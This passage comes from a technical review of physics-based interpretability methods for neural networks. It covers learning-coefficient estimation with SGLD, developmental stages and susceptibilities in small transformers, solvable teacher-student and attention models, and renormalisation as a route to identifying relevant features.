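The first is localisation, which adds a penalty of (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖² to the exponent to pull the weights back towards w\*. This is needed because the full posterior contains distant solutions that have nothing to do with the trained network. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the penalty's strength γ should be chosen so that the sampled region is large enough to capture the valley's volume without including neighbouring valleys.

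Lau and colleagues set the inverse temperature β to 1/log n, which makes the ensemble hotter than the ordinary posterior. At this temperature the average of nL_n is approximately nL_n(w\*) + λ log n, which are also the two leading terms of the free energy.

Averaging then gives the estimate

λ̂ = nβ [⟨L_n(w)⟩ − L_n(w\*)],

where the angle brackets denote the average over the ensemble. The volume law explains why this works. At inverse temperature β, the probability of an excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1) exp(−nβε), and the mean of that distribution is λ/(nβ). If nβ = 1,000 and the loss rises from 2.00 to 2.05 on average, the estimate is 50. Physicists know a special case as the equipartition theorem, by which each quadratic degree of freedom has an average energy of half the temperature.

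To draw weight settings from the ensemble, Lau and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting from w\*, each step changes the weights by

Δw = (η/2) [−nβ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w\* − w)] + noise,

where η is the step size, L_batch is the loss on a small random batch of examples, and the noise is Gaussian with variance η. The gradient pushes the weights downhill, the γ term pulls them towards w\*, and the noise keeps them moving. The method records the loss at every step, often in several independent chains, and puts the average into the formula for λ̂.

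Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear function between them. Such a network computes a single matrix multiplication, but its weight space is complicated, and its exact learning coefficients are known. The estimates closely matched the exact values in networks with up to 100 million parameters. This is good evidence that the method can handle very many weights, but networks with nonlinear functions could have harder geometry.

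In ordinary networks the estimate depends on the settings. Ji and colleagues give a formula for a purely quadratic loss, in which a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ).

With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a direction with μ = 1,000 contributes 0.495, close to the true value of 1/2, but one with μ = 10 contributes only 0.25. The estimate therefore counts the directions steeper than a threshold the researcher chooses. It diverges if the step is too large and doesn't settle if the step is too small. If the pull is too weak, the chain escapes to a better solution. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) objects that SGLD needs many passes through the data to settle, and proposes a different measure of volume that needs fewer samples.

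For these reasons, comparisons between estimates made with the same settings are more informative than the absolute values. Lau and colleagues made such comparisons on ResNet18, a network that classifies images. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the LLC and raised accuracy on new images, even when the training loss had fallen to zero and no longer differed between runs.

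### Stages in the training of small transformers

The most direct use of the LLC is to track a network while it learns. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with about 3 million parameters for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. The model had two layers, each with eight attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They estimated the LLC at many points in training and marked a stage boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off. They looked for changes in the network's behaviour and internal structure only after marking these boundaries.

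| Training steps | What the network learned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow the current one | Its predictions came close to the best possible from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens | Its loss on these sequences improved sharply, and it began to depend on information about position |
| 6,500–8,500 | The first part of the induction circuit | Two first-layer heads attended more to the previous token |
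| 8,500–17,000 | The rest of the induction circuit | Two second-layer heads began to attend to earlier occurrences of the current token |
| 17,000–50,000 | Nothing significant that they could find | |

An induction circuit continues repeated text. For example, the model's tokeniser splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears again, a model with this circuit can find the earlier "D" and predict "urs". First-layer heads pass along information about which token came before, and second-layer heads use it to find the right place to copy from. Researchers already knew about this circuit, so it was a good test of whether the stages identified using the LLC correspond to anything real. The heads that would later form the circuit began to exchange information in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any sign of it.

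Hoogland and colleagues repeated the measurement with five random seeds, and the first four stages appeared in every run. In three runs the last stage divided further, at a point where the estimates were noisy. The boundaries also depend on how much the researchers smooth the curve and how flat a stretch must be to count. In a one-layer model, similar changes in behaviour also came at 900 steps, but the LLC had two boundaries by that point, and the paper does not explain the drop between them.

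A second experiment used a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that solved small regression problems. Each input contained up to eight pairs (x, y) generated by a hidden linear rule plus noise, and the network had to infer the rule from the earlier pairs to predict the next y. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to ignore the examples and predict zero, the best answer without them. By step 40,000 it had learned to use them. The LLC fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000, while the network kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, shrank to zero over the same period. This left other weights with no effect on the output, which could explain part of the fall in the LLC.

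In this second network, Hoogland and colleagues also tracked simpler measures, the total curvature of the loss and its largest curvatures, but these identified only one of the four stage boundaries. The LLC therefore detected something these measures missed. However, the comparison did not include every measure of curvature. Ji and colleagues also argue that any LLC estimate near a trained network consists of the Fisher information plus corrections, so researchers need to compute both the LLC and the Fisher information.

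The theory also does not easily explain the decreases. In the worked switch, more data favoured a solution with lower loss and higher λ. Under the formula, a fall in λ at constant loss can also lower the free energy, but an ideal Bayesian learner would already have favoured the solution with the lower λ. Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of these stages an open problem. They also say that they have shown only that changes in the LLC coincide with changes in structure, not that they cause them. They chose their behavioural measures knowing what such models tend to learn, which makes finding a match easier than predicting one in advance. A more basic problem is that the theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum, and a half-trained network is usually not at one. The estimates were stable anyway, but nobody has explained why.

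Estimating the LLC also took a lot of computation. Training the language model took about 6 hours on one graphics processor, while estimating its LLC throughout training took about 200 hours. Later runs with fewer chains needed much less computation.

### Susceptibilities

The LLC is a single number for the whole network, so it can indicate that something changed but not which part changed or what that part does. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses another tool from physics, susceptibility, to connect parts of a network with patterns in its data. Physicists apply a weak outside field to a magnet and measure how much its magnetisation changes. The ratio of the change to the field is the magnet's susceptibility. They can also calculate it without applying a field, from the magnetisation's random fluctuations.

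In a network, the equivalent of the field is a small change in the data. Replace a fraction h of the original text with something else, such as computer code. The equivalent of the magnetisation is an observable for a chosen component C, for instance one attention head. Baker and colleagues use φ_C, the rise in the overall loss when the weights of C move and all other weights stay at their trained values. The susceptibility is

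χ = (1/nβ) ∂⟨φ_C⟩/∂h, evaluated at h = 0.

The change in the data enters only through the loss in the exponent of the tempered posterior. Differentiating the exponential therefore produces a factor of −nβΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the original text. The normalising constant Z changes as well, which subtracts the product of the two averages. The result is

χ = −[⟨φ_C ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ_C⟩⟨ΔL⟩] = −Cov(φ_C, ΔL).

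The covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together across samples from the original ensemble, so estimating it doesn't require retraining the network on new data.

The new data can be a single token y in one context x, in which case ΔL is the loss on that token minus the overall loss. Suppose four draws of a head's weights raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and ΔL for the same draws is 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The two rise together with a covariance of 0.0125, so χ = −0.0125. If ΔL instead fell from 1.3 to 1.0 across the four draws, χ would be +0.0125.

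Baker and colleagues interpret the sign after subtracting each head's average over all tokens. A negative value means disturbances that damage the model also tend to make this token less likely, so the head probably helps to predict it, which they call expression. A positive value means damaging disturbances make the token more likely, so the head probably holds it back, which they call suppression.

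A response matrix collects these numbers, with a row for each token in its context and a column for each component. Heads that do related work should have similar columns, and tokens that depend on the same mechanism should have similar rows. The researchers can then look for a few patterns that account for most of the matrix.

### Separating functional modules in a small language model

Baker and colleagues tried this on the same kind of two-layer, 3-million-parameter transformer. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen collections of text, including code, patents, legal opinions and emails. For each layer, they built a response matrix with eight columns, one per head, and applied principal component analysis to it.

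The largest component was nearly the same for all the heads in a layer. It accounted for 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second, and roughly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. Baker and colleagues suggest that it reflects the model's ability to divide text into words. Some of it may come from the estimator. The fluctuations of φ_C come from draws in which only one head's weights move, but the average loss on each token comes from separate draws in which all the weights move. That average is the same for every head, so it adds a common pattern to all the columns.

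The second component separated the five heads of the induction circuit, which had positive values, from the other eleven heads, which had negative ones. George Wang and colleagues had identified the circuit's heads in 2024, three in the first layer and two in the second. In the data, the component contrasted induction patterns with word endings. The circuit's heads tended to express induction patterns and suppress word endings, while the other heads tended to do the opposite.

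This component explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it is unlikely to be noise. There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, and the analysis found the known division in both layers. It did so again in all four networks that Baker and colleagues trained from different seeds. Still, a researcher who did not already know the circuit might have had little reason to take such a small component seriously.

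The third component was less clear. It was connected with closing brackets, and Wang and colleagues had previously used ablation to link three of its five positive heads in the two layers to matching brackets. The component explained 0.7% of the variance in the first layer and 0.1% in the second.

Baker and colleagues also checked whether susceptibilities repeat measurements that need less compute. Susceptibilities correlated very weakly with the loss on each token and with the change in that loss after ablating a head. They therefore provide new information, but ablation does not independently confirm their individual values. The main technical weakness is the sampling, because the draws are correlated and the effect of the SGLD settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood.

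The analysis recovered known modules from the weights and data without prior information about which heads belonged together. For larger models, Baker and colleagues expect to need more sophisticated methods than principal component analysis. They estimate that computing susceptibilities for all 384 heads of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model costs about $5,000 for a single point in training.

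## The case for deriving features from solvable models

Researchers need a trained network to estimate a learning coefficient or a susceptibility. Some physicists instead try to use a network's architecture, the statistics of its data and the number of examples to calculate, before training, what it will learn. Ringel (2025), in *Field theory approach to DNNs, a potential common language*, lists three questions for such a theory: why training is relatively easy, why networks generalise, and which features of the data they use.

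Answering the last question would give interpretability the list of features that SAEs have not provided, along with testable predictions, such as how many examples a network needs before a feature appears. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* that learning is largely about probability distributions over functions, and that physicists already have well-developed tools for studying those. But exact calculations usually require simple models, with random Gaussian inputs, very wide layers or very long inputs, and only one or two layers of weights.

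### A very wide network is a fixed kernel

The easiest network to solve has infinitely many neurons. Take a two-layer network with N hidden neurons and random weights,

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x).

The output is a sum of many independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as N grows. Its values at two inputs x and x′ are correlated, and (if the aᵢ have variance 1) their covariance is

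K(x, x′) = the average of φ(w·x) φ(w·x′) over random w.

The wider the network, the less each neuron has to change to fit a given set of examples. In the limit of infinite width, the individual neurons do not change at all, although their combined output does, so the network's kernel is the same after training as before. Theorists call this lazy training.

The kernel also determines how fast the network learns each pattern. Consider the tempered posterior over such networks, with the sum of squared errors on P examples as the energy and 2κ as the temperature. If part of the target lies along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ, the ensemble's average output reproduces roughly a fraction

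λ / (λ + κ/P)

of that part. With κ = 1 and λ = 0.01, the fraction is 9% after 10 examples, 50% after 100 and 91% after 1,000.

The eigenfunctions depend on the architecture and the inputs but not on the labels, so the network cannot learn which properties of the input matter for its task. Suppose the inputs have d = 100 independent Gaussian coordinates and the target is a cubic function of a single direction. The kernel treats all directions alike, and a cubic pattern along any of them has an eigenvalue of order 1/d³, so the network needs on the order of a million examples. A network that found the right direction would only have to learn a function of one variable.

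### Kernels that adapt to the data

A theory of feature learning must let the kernel change. Theorists can do this by increasing the number of examples along with the width, or by scaling down the network's output so that the neurons have to move further to fit the data. The kernel then depends on the neurons, the neurons respond to the remaining error, and the error depends on the kernel, so the solution must be self-consistent, like the magnetisation in m = tanh(Jm/T). Theorists can look for it in the same way, by repeated substitution.

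Kirsten Fischer, Moritz Helias and their colleagues developed such a theory for deep networks in *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024). They found that scaling down only the final output strengthened adaptation in every layer of a three-layer example. The smaller output leaves a larger error, which the network passes back through all its layers.

In *From Kernels to Features*, Rubin, Fischer and colleagues (2025) distinguish theories in which training only rescales the kernel from those in which the kernel adapts in particular directions. Rescaling multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor, and they note that the resulting network generalises about as well as one with a fixed kernel. Adaptation increases the eigenvalues of the patterns that help with the task.

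Suppose pattern A is the target and pattern B is irrelevant, both have eigenvalue 0.01, and there are 10 examples with κ = 1. With a fixed kernel, the network learns 9% of A. Multiplying both eigenvalues by ten raises this to 50%, but the network also fits about half of any label noise that resembles B. Raising only A's eigenvalue gives the same 50% of A, while the network fits only 9% of that noise. The average output along A is the same whether one or both eigenvalues are raised, so a theory can predict it correctly and still be wrong about the representation. For interpretability, the adapted kernel is more useful than the predicted output because the eigenfunctions whose eigenvalues grew are candidate features.

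### Equilibrium and dynamics

These kernels describe the equilibrium ensemble that a network would reach after very long training with noise and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). The equations are simpler because they leave out time, but this also means they cannot show the order in which features form or whether ordinary training gets stuck before reaching equilibrium.

Dynamical mean-field theory describes the training process itself. Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan developed it for wide networks that learn features in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022). At infinite width, each neuron responds only to averages over the others, as each spin does in the mean-field magnet. In every layer, these averages form two kernels. One compares the activations for input x at time t with those for input x′ at time s, and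 the other does the same for the gradients. To solve the theory, a researcher guesses the kernels, simulates many single neurons subject to random forces with matching statistics, averages over them to get new kernels, and repeats.

This removes the assumption of equilibrium, but the calculation grows quickly. With 100 examples and 100 time steps, each kernel has 100 million entries. The calculation also produces numerical curves, and it can be hard to tell from them why a feature appeared. Most of the precise results about when features appear therefore come from equilibrium theories or from studies of the lowest point of the loss.

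### Teachers, students and overlaps

Researchers need to know what the right feature is before they can say that a network has learned it. Physicists set the feature in advance by using two networks. A teacher with fixed hidden weights labels random inputs, and a student trains on the labelled examples. The overlap, the dot product of a student's weight vector with a teacher's, measures how much of the feature the student has found. A student that has recovered the teacher's direction has a cosine similarity with it near 1, while two random directions in 1,000 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.03.

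The overlap is an order parameter, like the magnetisation. The sample complexity α = n/d, the number of examples per input dimension, usually replaces temperature as the control parameter. As n and d grow without limit at a fixed α, the overlaps stop varying from one random training set to the next. A problem with thousands of weights then reduces to a few equations for a few overlaps, and a change in the solution of these equations can be a true phase transition.

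### From position to meaning in an attention layer

In an attention layer, each token's output is a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights can depend on the tokens' positions or on their content. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) solved a small layer that can learn either mechanism.

Each input has two tokens, both random Gaussian vectors with d entries. The student marks their positions by adding a fixed vector p to the first token and −p to the second. It projects the two tokens onto its single trainable vector Q to get h₁ and h₂. Token i attends to token j with score hᵢhⱼ, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one.

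If Q points along p, the projections mostly reflect position. With h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = −0.45, each token scores 0.20 with itself and −0.20 with the other, so it gives itself a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4, whatever the tokens contain. If Q points along a direction of meaning, the weights depend on content. A token with projection 1 gives its partner a weight of 0.38 if the partner's projection is 0.5, and 0.18 if it is −0.5, whichever token comes first.

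The teacher's attention combines content and position. A share 1 − ω comes from content, through a hidden vector Q\*, and a share ω comes from a fixed table of positional weights. In the main example, ω is 0.3 and the table's weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The student cannot copy this mixture exactly because it has only one vector to represent both parts.

Cui and colleagues describe the student with two overlaps, θ between Q and Q\*, and m between Q and p. Their equations have two solutions that matter:

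| Solution | Overlap with meaning, θ | Overlap with position, m | Lower training loss when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 0 | Above 0 | α is below a threshold α_c |
| Semantic | Above 0 | 0 | α is above α_c |

At α_c the lowest point of the training loss moves from one solution to the other, and both overlaps jump, as at a first-order transition. The error on new inputs also drops noticeably. The threshold rises with ω because the teacher's use of meaning becomes weaker and takes more data to detect. Below α_c the attention layer does worse than a linear layer that can use only position. It starts to do better at a second threshold, which was at or above α_c in every setting that Cui and colleagues tried.

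They checked the theory by training the layer with gradient descent at d = 1,000, averaging over 24 random problems for each point. The measured overlaps and errors agreed well with the predictions, and the agreement improved as d and n grew together. But they started each run near the solution they expected, at p below the threshold and at Q\* above it. Nobody training a real network could start at Q\*, because Q\* is what the training is meant to find. From random starting weights at d = 100, the optimiser Adam sometimes reached the positional solution and sometimes the semantic one. In larger dimensions it found the semantic solution less often than the positional one, and in many runs it found neither. The theory therefore predicts which solution is best for a given amount of data, but not which one a training run will find.

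The derivation also assumes that an iterative algorithm converges, which Cui and colleagues believe but have not proved. The positional-to-semantic switch seems fairly robust. It persisted in experiments with correlated tokens, with separate vectors for the two sides of each attention score, and with an additional trainable matrix. With the first two changes, the switch required more data.

Competing mechanisms also appear in a more ordinary task, which suggests that they are not peculiar to this model. Cui and colleagues trained a small transformer to count how often each token occurs in a sequence of 15. They obtained two solutions, both with nearly 100% accuracy, by at first withholding either positional or token information from part of the network. In one solution, the attention pattern was almost the same for every input, while in the other, identical tokens attended to one another.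 Both solutions stayed nearly unchanged when training continued without the restriction. A researcher could not have determined from accuracy alone which algorithm the network was using.

### When neurons and heads specialise

In a layer with several neurons, we can also ask whether each neuron learns its own feature. With few examples, two student neurons may each have an overlap of, say, 0.4 with each of two teacher neurons, so swapping the students leaves the overlaps unchanged. With more examples, one student's overlaps can become 0.9 and 0.1, and the other's 0.1 and 0.9. Physicists call this specialisation and have studied it as a phase transition since the early 1990s, mostly in networks with only a few hidden neurons.

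Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, extended the theory to two-layer networks whose hidden layer grows in proportion to the input dimension, with about as many examples as weights. This setting is closer to practice than a handful of neurons or an infinitely wide lazy layer. They found several learning transitions as the data increased, with specialisation appearing only once there were enough data. Even then, practical training algorithms could have trouble finding the specialised solution. Barbier and colleagues suggest that an efficient algorithm may need more data to find the solution than it takes to determine it.

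Attention heads can specialise too. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) studied a layer that must find the one informative token in a sequence of otherwise random ones. That token contains a signal built from a few hidden directions, and each head has one trainable vector for detecting it. They calculated the overlap of every head with every direction and found true phase transitions in α. When the directions differ in strength, the heads learn them one after another, from strongest to weakest, each at its own threshold, so weak features need more data even if the learner always finds the best solution.

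In the same model, attention heads trained on few examples with weak regularisation (a small penalty on large weights) become different from one another by fitting different chance details of the training set, without learning different features. This matters for interpreting attention patterns, because two heads with distinct patterns need not have distinct functions.

Simulations with 2,000-dimensional tokens matched these predictions in the regimes Catteau and colleagues tested. The calculation uses the replica method, which averages over random training sets by treating several copies of the student at once. It assumes that every pair of copies is equally similar, and nobody has proved that assumption for this model.

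They also looked for the effect in language by training small BERT models, which predict missing words, from scratch on fixed sets of real text of different sizes, with five runs for each size. To measure specialisation, they counted how often the best attention head linked a word to its grammatical parent. This score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, with abrupt changes in the loss. The resemblance to the solvable model is only qualitative, since no theory predicts where the rise should occur in BERT.

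### How softmax makes copying appear suddenly

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied the first part of the induction circuit, the head that copies information from the previous token. They trained a single attention layer to do only this copying on sequences of random tokens, and calculated the free energy of each attention pattern.

Symmetry reduces the attention pattern to a mixture of uniform attention to every token and attention to the previous token alone, which is copying. With softmax attention, the free energy has one valley near uniform attention and another near copying. The copying valley becomes the deeper one at about 300 training sequences, and the layer switches to it abruptly, in a first-order transition. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, uniform attention first grows continuously from zero, and copying then gradually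 replaces it.

The theory agreed closely with networks trained by Adam and with samples drawn by SGLD. For softmax, every Adam run reached the predicted solution. For linear attention, some runs ended elsewhere, and the comparison excludes them. The theory also predicts that the threshold grows roughly as L(ln L)², where L is the sequence length, so going from 25 tokens to 100 should require about eight times as many sequences. These results hold for one head in one layer, with uniformly random tokens, a very large internal dimension and strong regularisation. A complete induction circuit needs at least one more layer, and Lavie and colleagues do not know whether adding one would change the kind of transition.

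They conclude that a first-order transition gives no advance signal, which would limit what anyone monitoring a model could predict. This may be too strong, because in their free energy the minimum corresponding to copying exists before it becomes the lowest. A method that explores the surrounding weight space might detect that minimum before the network's behaviour changes.

### How much data a feature needs

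Exact solutions take a lot of work, and each one covers a single architecture. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, give up exactness and estimate only how the required number of examples grows with the dimensions of the network. Their argument starts from luck. A network with random weights has some tiny probability of already computing the target function, which can be written as e^(−E). On average, each example can raise the logarithm of that probability by at most k/2κ, where k is the mean squared error of a random network. The number of examples must therefore be at least

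P ≈ 2κE/k.

If κ = k = 1 and E = 1,000, the network needs at least 2,000 examples. We still have to find E, and a random network is most likely to succeed in the least improbable way.

Return to the cubic function of one direction in d = 100 dimensions, and take a two-layer network with N = 10,000 hidden neurons. Suppose M of the neurons happen to point along the right direction. Each weight has variance 1/d, so the logarithm of the probability that one neuron does so is about −d/2. For M neurons the cost is Md/2. Their output weights must also be unusually large. These have variance 1/N, and each must be about 1/M for the M contributions to add up to one, which costs another N/2M. Without the factors of ½ the total is

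E ~ Md + N/M.

With 5 specialised neurons this gives 500 + 2,000 = 2,500. With 10 it gives 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000, and with 20 it gives 2,000 + 500 = 2,500. The total is smallest at M = √(N/d) = 10, and E then grows as √(Nd). A network that specialises therefore needs thousands of examples where the fixed kernel needed about a million. The calculation also predicts the network's internal structure, with around ten neurons specialised for the feature.

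In a three-layer network, different layers can do the specialising. Let the hidden layers have N₁ and N₂ = 10,000 neurons, again with d = 100. Leaving out constant factors, Rubin and colleagues find these scales for E:

| What adapts | Scale of E | N₁ = 125 | N₁ = 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | d³ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| A few second-layer neurons line up with the direction | √(N₂d) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
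| A few first-layer neurons line up with the direction, and every second-layer neuron leans slightly towards the cubic function | (N₁N₂d)^(1/3) | 500 | 2,000 |

The feature should appear in the first layer if that layer is narrow, and move to the second layer if the first is wide. An interpretability researcher who compared two such networks might conclude that they had learned different algorithms, even though the difference came only from the width of the first layer.

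Rubin and colleagues tested their predictions by training three-layer networks with noise added to the gradient steps. The number of specialised first-layer neurons grew roughly as the cube root of N₁, as predicted, until the second layer took over. When all the widths grew in proportion to d, so did the number of examples needed, and the onset of learning became sharper, as expected of a phase transition. For a softmax attention layer with a different cubic target, they predicted that the number of examples needed would grow as the square root of the sequence length, so that sequences four times as long would need only twice as many examples, and the measurements agreed.

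The method predicts growth rates much better than absolute numbers. The argument from luck gives a strict minimum for P, but the approximation used for E can overestimate E, so the final figure is not a guaranteed minimum. The rules for how a feature passes from layer to layer are heuristics that Rubin and colleagues justify partly by observation. The worked cases mostly use Gaussian inputs and a single hidden feature. Rubin and colleagues say the method does not yet handle superposition, and that is where interpretability researchers most need help.

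Depth is the other large gap. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (2026) describes recent feature-learning theory as centred on shallow networks, and proposes a solvable deep network for data such as images. Its first layer learns features of separate small patches, and each later layer combines them over a larger area, a form of coarse-graining. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) instead builds one kernel per layer, and the simple features that correlate with the labels in one layer determine the kernel of the next. In both models, a later layer can use only the features that earlier layers pass on, so the theory has to specify which features each layer passes on.

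## The case for renormalisation as a way to find the features that matter

Physicists use renormalisation to work out which details of a system still matter in a coarser description of it. They remove some of the finest details, adjust the description so that its predictions about everything that remains stay the same, and repeat. Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson developed the method for systems near a phase transition, where mean-field theory often fails. Some researchers now hope to use it on neural networks to find the few features that shape their large-scale behaviour.

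### Removing every second spin

In a chain of spins where each spin interacts only with its two neighbours, the Gibbs distribution is proportional to exp(K Σ sᵢsᵢ₊₁). The coupling K is the interaction strength divided by the temperature, and a positive K makes neighbours tend to point the same way.

Now remove every second spin. Removing a spin means adding up the probabilities for both of its values, which leaves a distribution over the other spins. For a spin between neighbours a and b, the two terms add up to

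exp(K(a + b)) + exp(−K(a + b)) = 2 cosh(K(a + b)).

This equals 2 cosh 2K if a and b agree and 2 if they differ. At K = 1 the two values are 7.52 and 2, so the removed spin favours agreement by a factor of 3.76. A direct coupling K′ between a and b would favour agreement by a factor of exp(2K′). The removed spin therefore has the same effect as a direct coupling with exp(2K′) = cosh 2K, which rearranges to

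tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

The new chain has the same form as the old one, but with half as many spins, spaced twice as far apart. The step ends with rescaling, which means measuring distance in units of the new spacing. Neighbours are then one unit apart again, so we can compare the two chains directly.

Repeated steps take K from 1 to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013. The calculation is exact for the spins that remain. In the original chain, spins two places apart have a correlation of (tanh 1)² = 0.58, and neighbours in the chain after the first step have the same correlation. After four steps, neighbouring spins are 16 original spacings apart and almost independent.

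### Fixed points, relevance and universality

A fixed point is a value of the couplings that a renormalisation step leaves unchanged. The chain has one at K = 0, where the spins are independent, and one at infinite K, where they all align. Any finite K flows towards zero, so the chain has no phase transition above zero temperature. Magnets in two or three dimensions have another fixed point at a finite coupling, corresponding to their phase transition. Gong and Xia (2026), in *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family*, identify zero as the chain's stable fixed point and claim that trained networks also reach stable fixed points. Researchers disagree about whether deep learning is a form of renormalisation.

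Close to a fixed point, each small deviation from it grows or shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. Deviations that grow are called relevant, and those that shrink are called irrelevant. In the chain at large K, exp(−2K) doubles at every step, so a slight rise from zero temperature is relevant.

The current size of a deviation is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose deviation A starts at 0.001 and doubles at every step, while deviation B starts at 0.1 and halves. After ten steps, A is about 1 and B is about 0.0001. An analyst who kept only the larger deviation at the start would have dropped A.

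Systems that differ only in irrelevant ways have the same large-scale behaviour, which physicists call universality. For example, some magnets and fluids follow power laws with the same exponents near their critical points, although they are made of quite different molecules. If neural networks had this property, an explanation of one network could leave out the irrelevant details and might also apply to other networks that differ only in those details.

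### Coarse-graining by the network and by the analyst

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, by Lauren Greenspan and her co-authors, makes the broadest case for using these ideas in interpretability. It argues that renormalisation suggests useful questions to ask about networks and useful constraints on the tools for studying them. It does not claim that networks are renormalisable in field theory's strict sense.

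They distinguish implicit renormalisation, which a network performs on its data during training or use, from explicit renormalisation, which an analyst performs on the network with a tool. Their clearest example of implicit renormalisation is the diffusion model, an image generator that learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. A little noise destroys textures and edges, and more noise also destroys shapes and overall composition, so the noise level orders the features from fine to coarse. The match with physics is loose even here, since the network learns to remove noise from samples, while a physicist follows an equilibrium ensemble as the scale changes.

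Language models have no such built-in scale. In a long text, the setting, the speaker and the topic change slowly, while the grammar changes from word to word. A model that tracks both has some hierarchy of features, but its training doesn't specify the order. Greenspan and colleagues expect to find several natural scales in such a model, and consider relating them to one another a core problem.

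Explicit renormalisation requires the analyst to choose a resolution, such as the number of clusters, the number of principal components or the size of an SAE's dictionary. The resolution can be coarser than the finest level at which the network has learned real structure, but it should not be finer, because the tool would then be describing noise. A large gap between the eigenvalues of a kernel might indicate that level.

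A full scheme needs more than a resolution:

| The analyst supplies | The scheme returns |
|---|---|
| Candidate features, such as directions in activation space, circuits or kernel eigenfunctions | A smaller set of effective features |
| A scale that orders them from fine to coarse, with a cutoff | A ranking of the remaining features by their effect on the chosen outputs |
| One or more outputs to preserve, with a tolerated error | A bound on how much the dropped features can change those outputs |

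The analyst also needs a reason to stop at a particular step. Four steps reduced the chain's coupling from 1 to 0.013, and further steps would leave spins with no detectable pattern. Greenspan and colleagues would stop at the level where they measure the network's behaviour, such as its performance on a task.

### A bound on what dropped features can do

Current tools, including SAEs, do not provide the bound in the last row of the table. A scheme with separation of scales would.

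In the chain, separation of scales holds exactly. Once we fix the spins on either side of a removed spin, its direction has no influence on any spin beyond them. Greenspan and colleagues call the general property hierarchical conditional independence. For a network, it would mean that once we fix the coarse features, varying the finer ones within their allowed range would hardly change the chosen output.

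Researchers can look for violations of the bound by disturbing the supposedly irrelevant directions and measuring the output, but passing such tests would not prove that the bound holds. Greenspan and colleagues expect the first proofs to be in toy models and under restricted conditions.

Many ways of coarse-graining a system lack this property. On a square grid of spins, removing every second spin creates direct couplings between spins that are far apart. The calculation remains exact, but the description gets more complicated. Physicists can drop the extra couplings to keep the description simple, but it is then only approximate. A neural network has dense connections, so it could easily be more like the grid than the chain.

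### What "near" could mean in a network

Interactions in magnets are usually local, meaning that each part interacts mainly with parts nearby, so influence fades with distance. In the chain at K = 1, the correlation between two spins is multiplied by 0.76 with each extra spacing, and is 0.004 at 20 spacings. Physicists use this kind of decay to prove that small-scale details have little effect far away.

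The neurons in an ordinary feedforward layer have no positions. Renumbering them, along with their weights, does not change the network's output, and each can affect every neuron in the next layer. Researchers therefore have to choose how to define distance between neurons.

They could measure it in the input, between pixels or tokens, but attention can link a pronoun directly to a name thousands of tokens earlier. They could also use the structure of the data, and treat two words as close if they belong to the same phrase. A third option is to use the network's own kernel, with the squared distance between inputs x and x′ given by

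K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′).

Here K is the kernel. If two inputs each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.95 with each other, the distance between them is √0.1, or about 0.32.

These choices can give different distances. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ by one word, but a network that has learned to judge drugs should place them far apart. Greenspan and colleagues warn that a badly chosen distance could produce a cryptic description in which everything interacts with everything else. In physics, many different coarse-graining schemes lead to the same large-scale theory, so the choice often matters less than one might expect, but nobody knows whether this is also true of neural networks.

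### Features too weak to learn

A kernel also provides a scale that needs no notion of position, because its eigenvalues rank its eigenfunctions from strong to weak. Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, used this ranking to renormalise Gaussian-process regression, which describes very wide networks in the lazy regime. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Regression updates this distribution using P labelled examples and assumes the labels contain noise of variance κ. A larger κ lets the fitted function differ more from the labels.

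As before, the network learns a fraction λ/(λ + κ/P) of the target's component along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ. This fraction is almost zero when λ is far below κ/P. Such weak components still affect how well the network learns the strong ones, so they can't simply be deleted from the theory.

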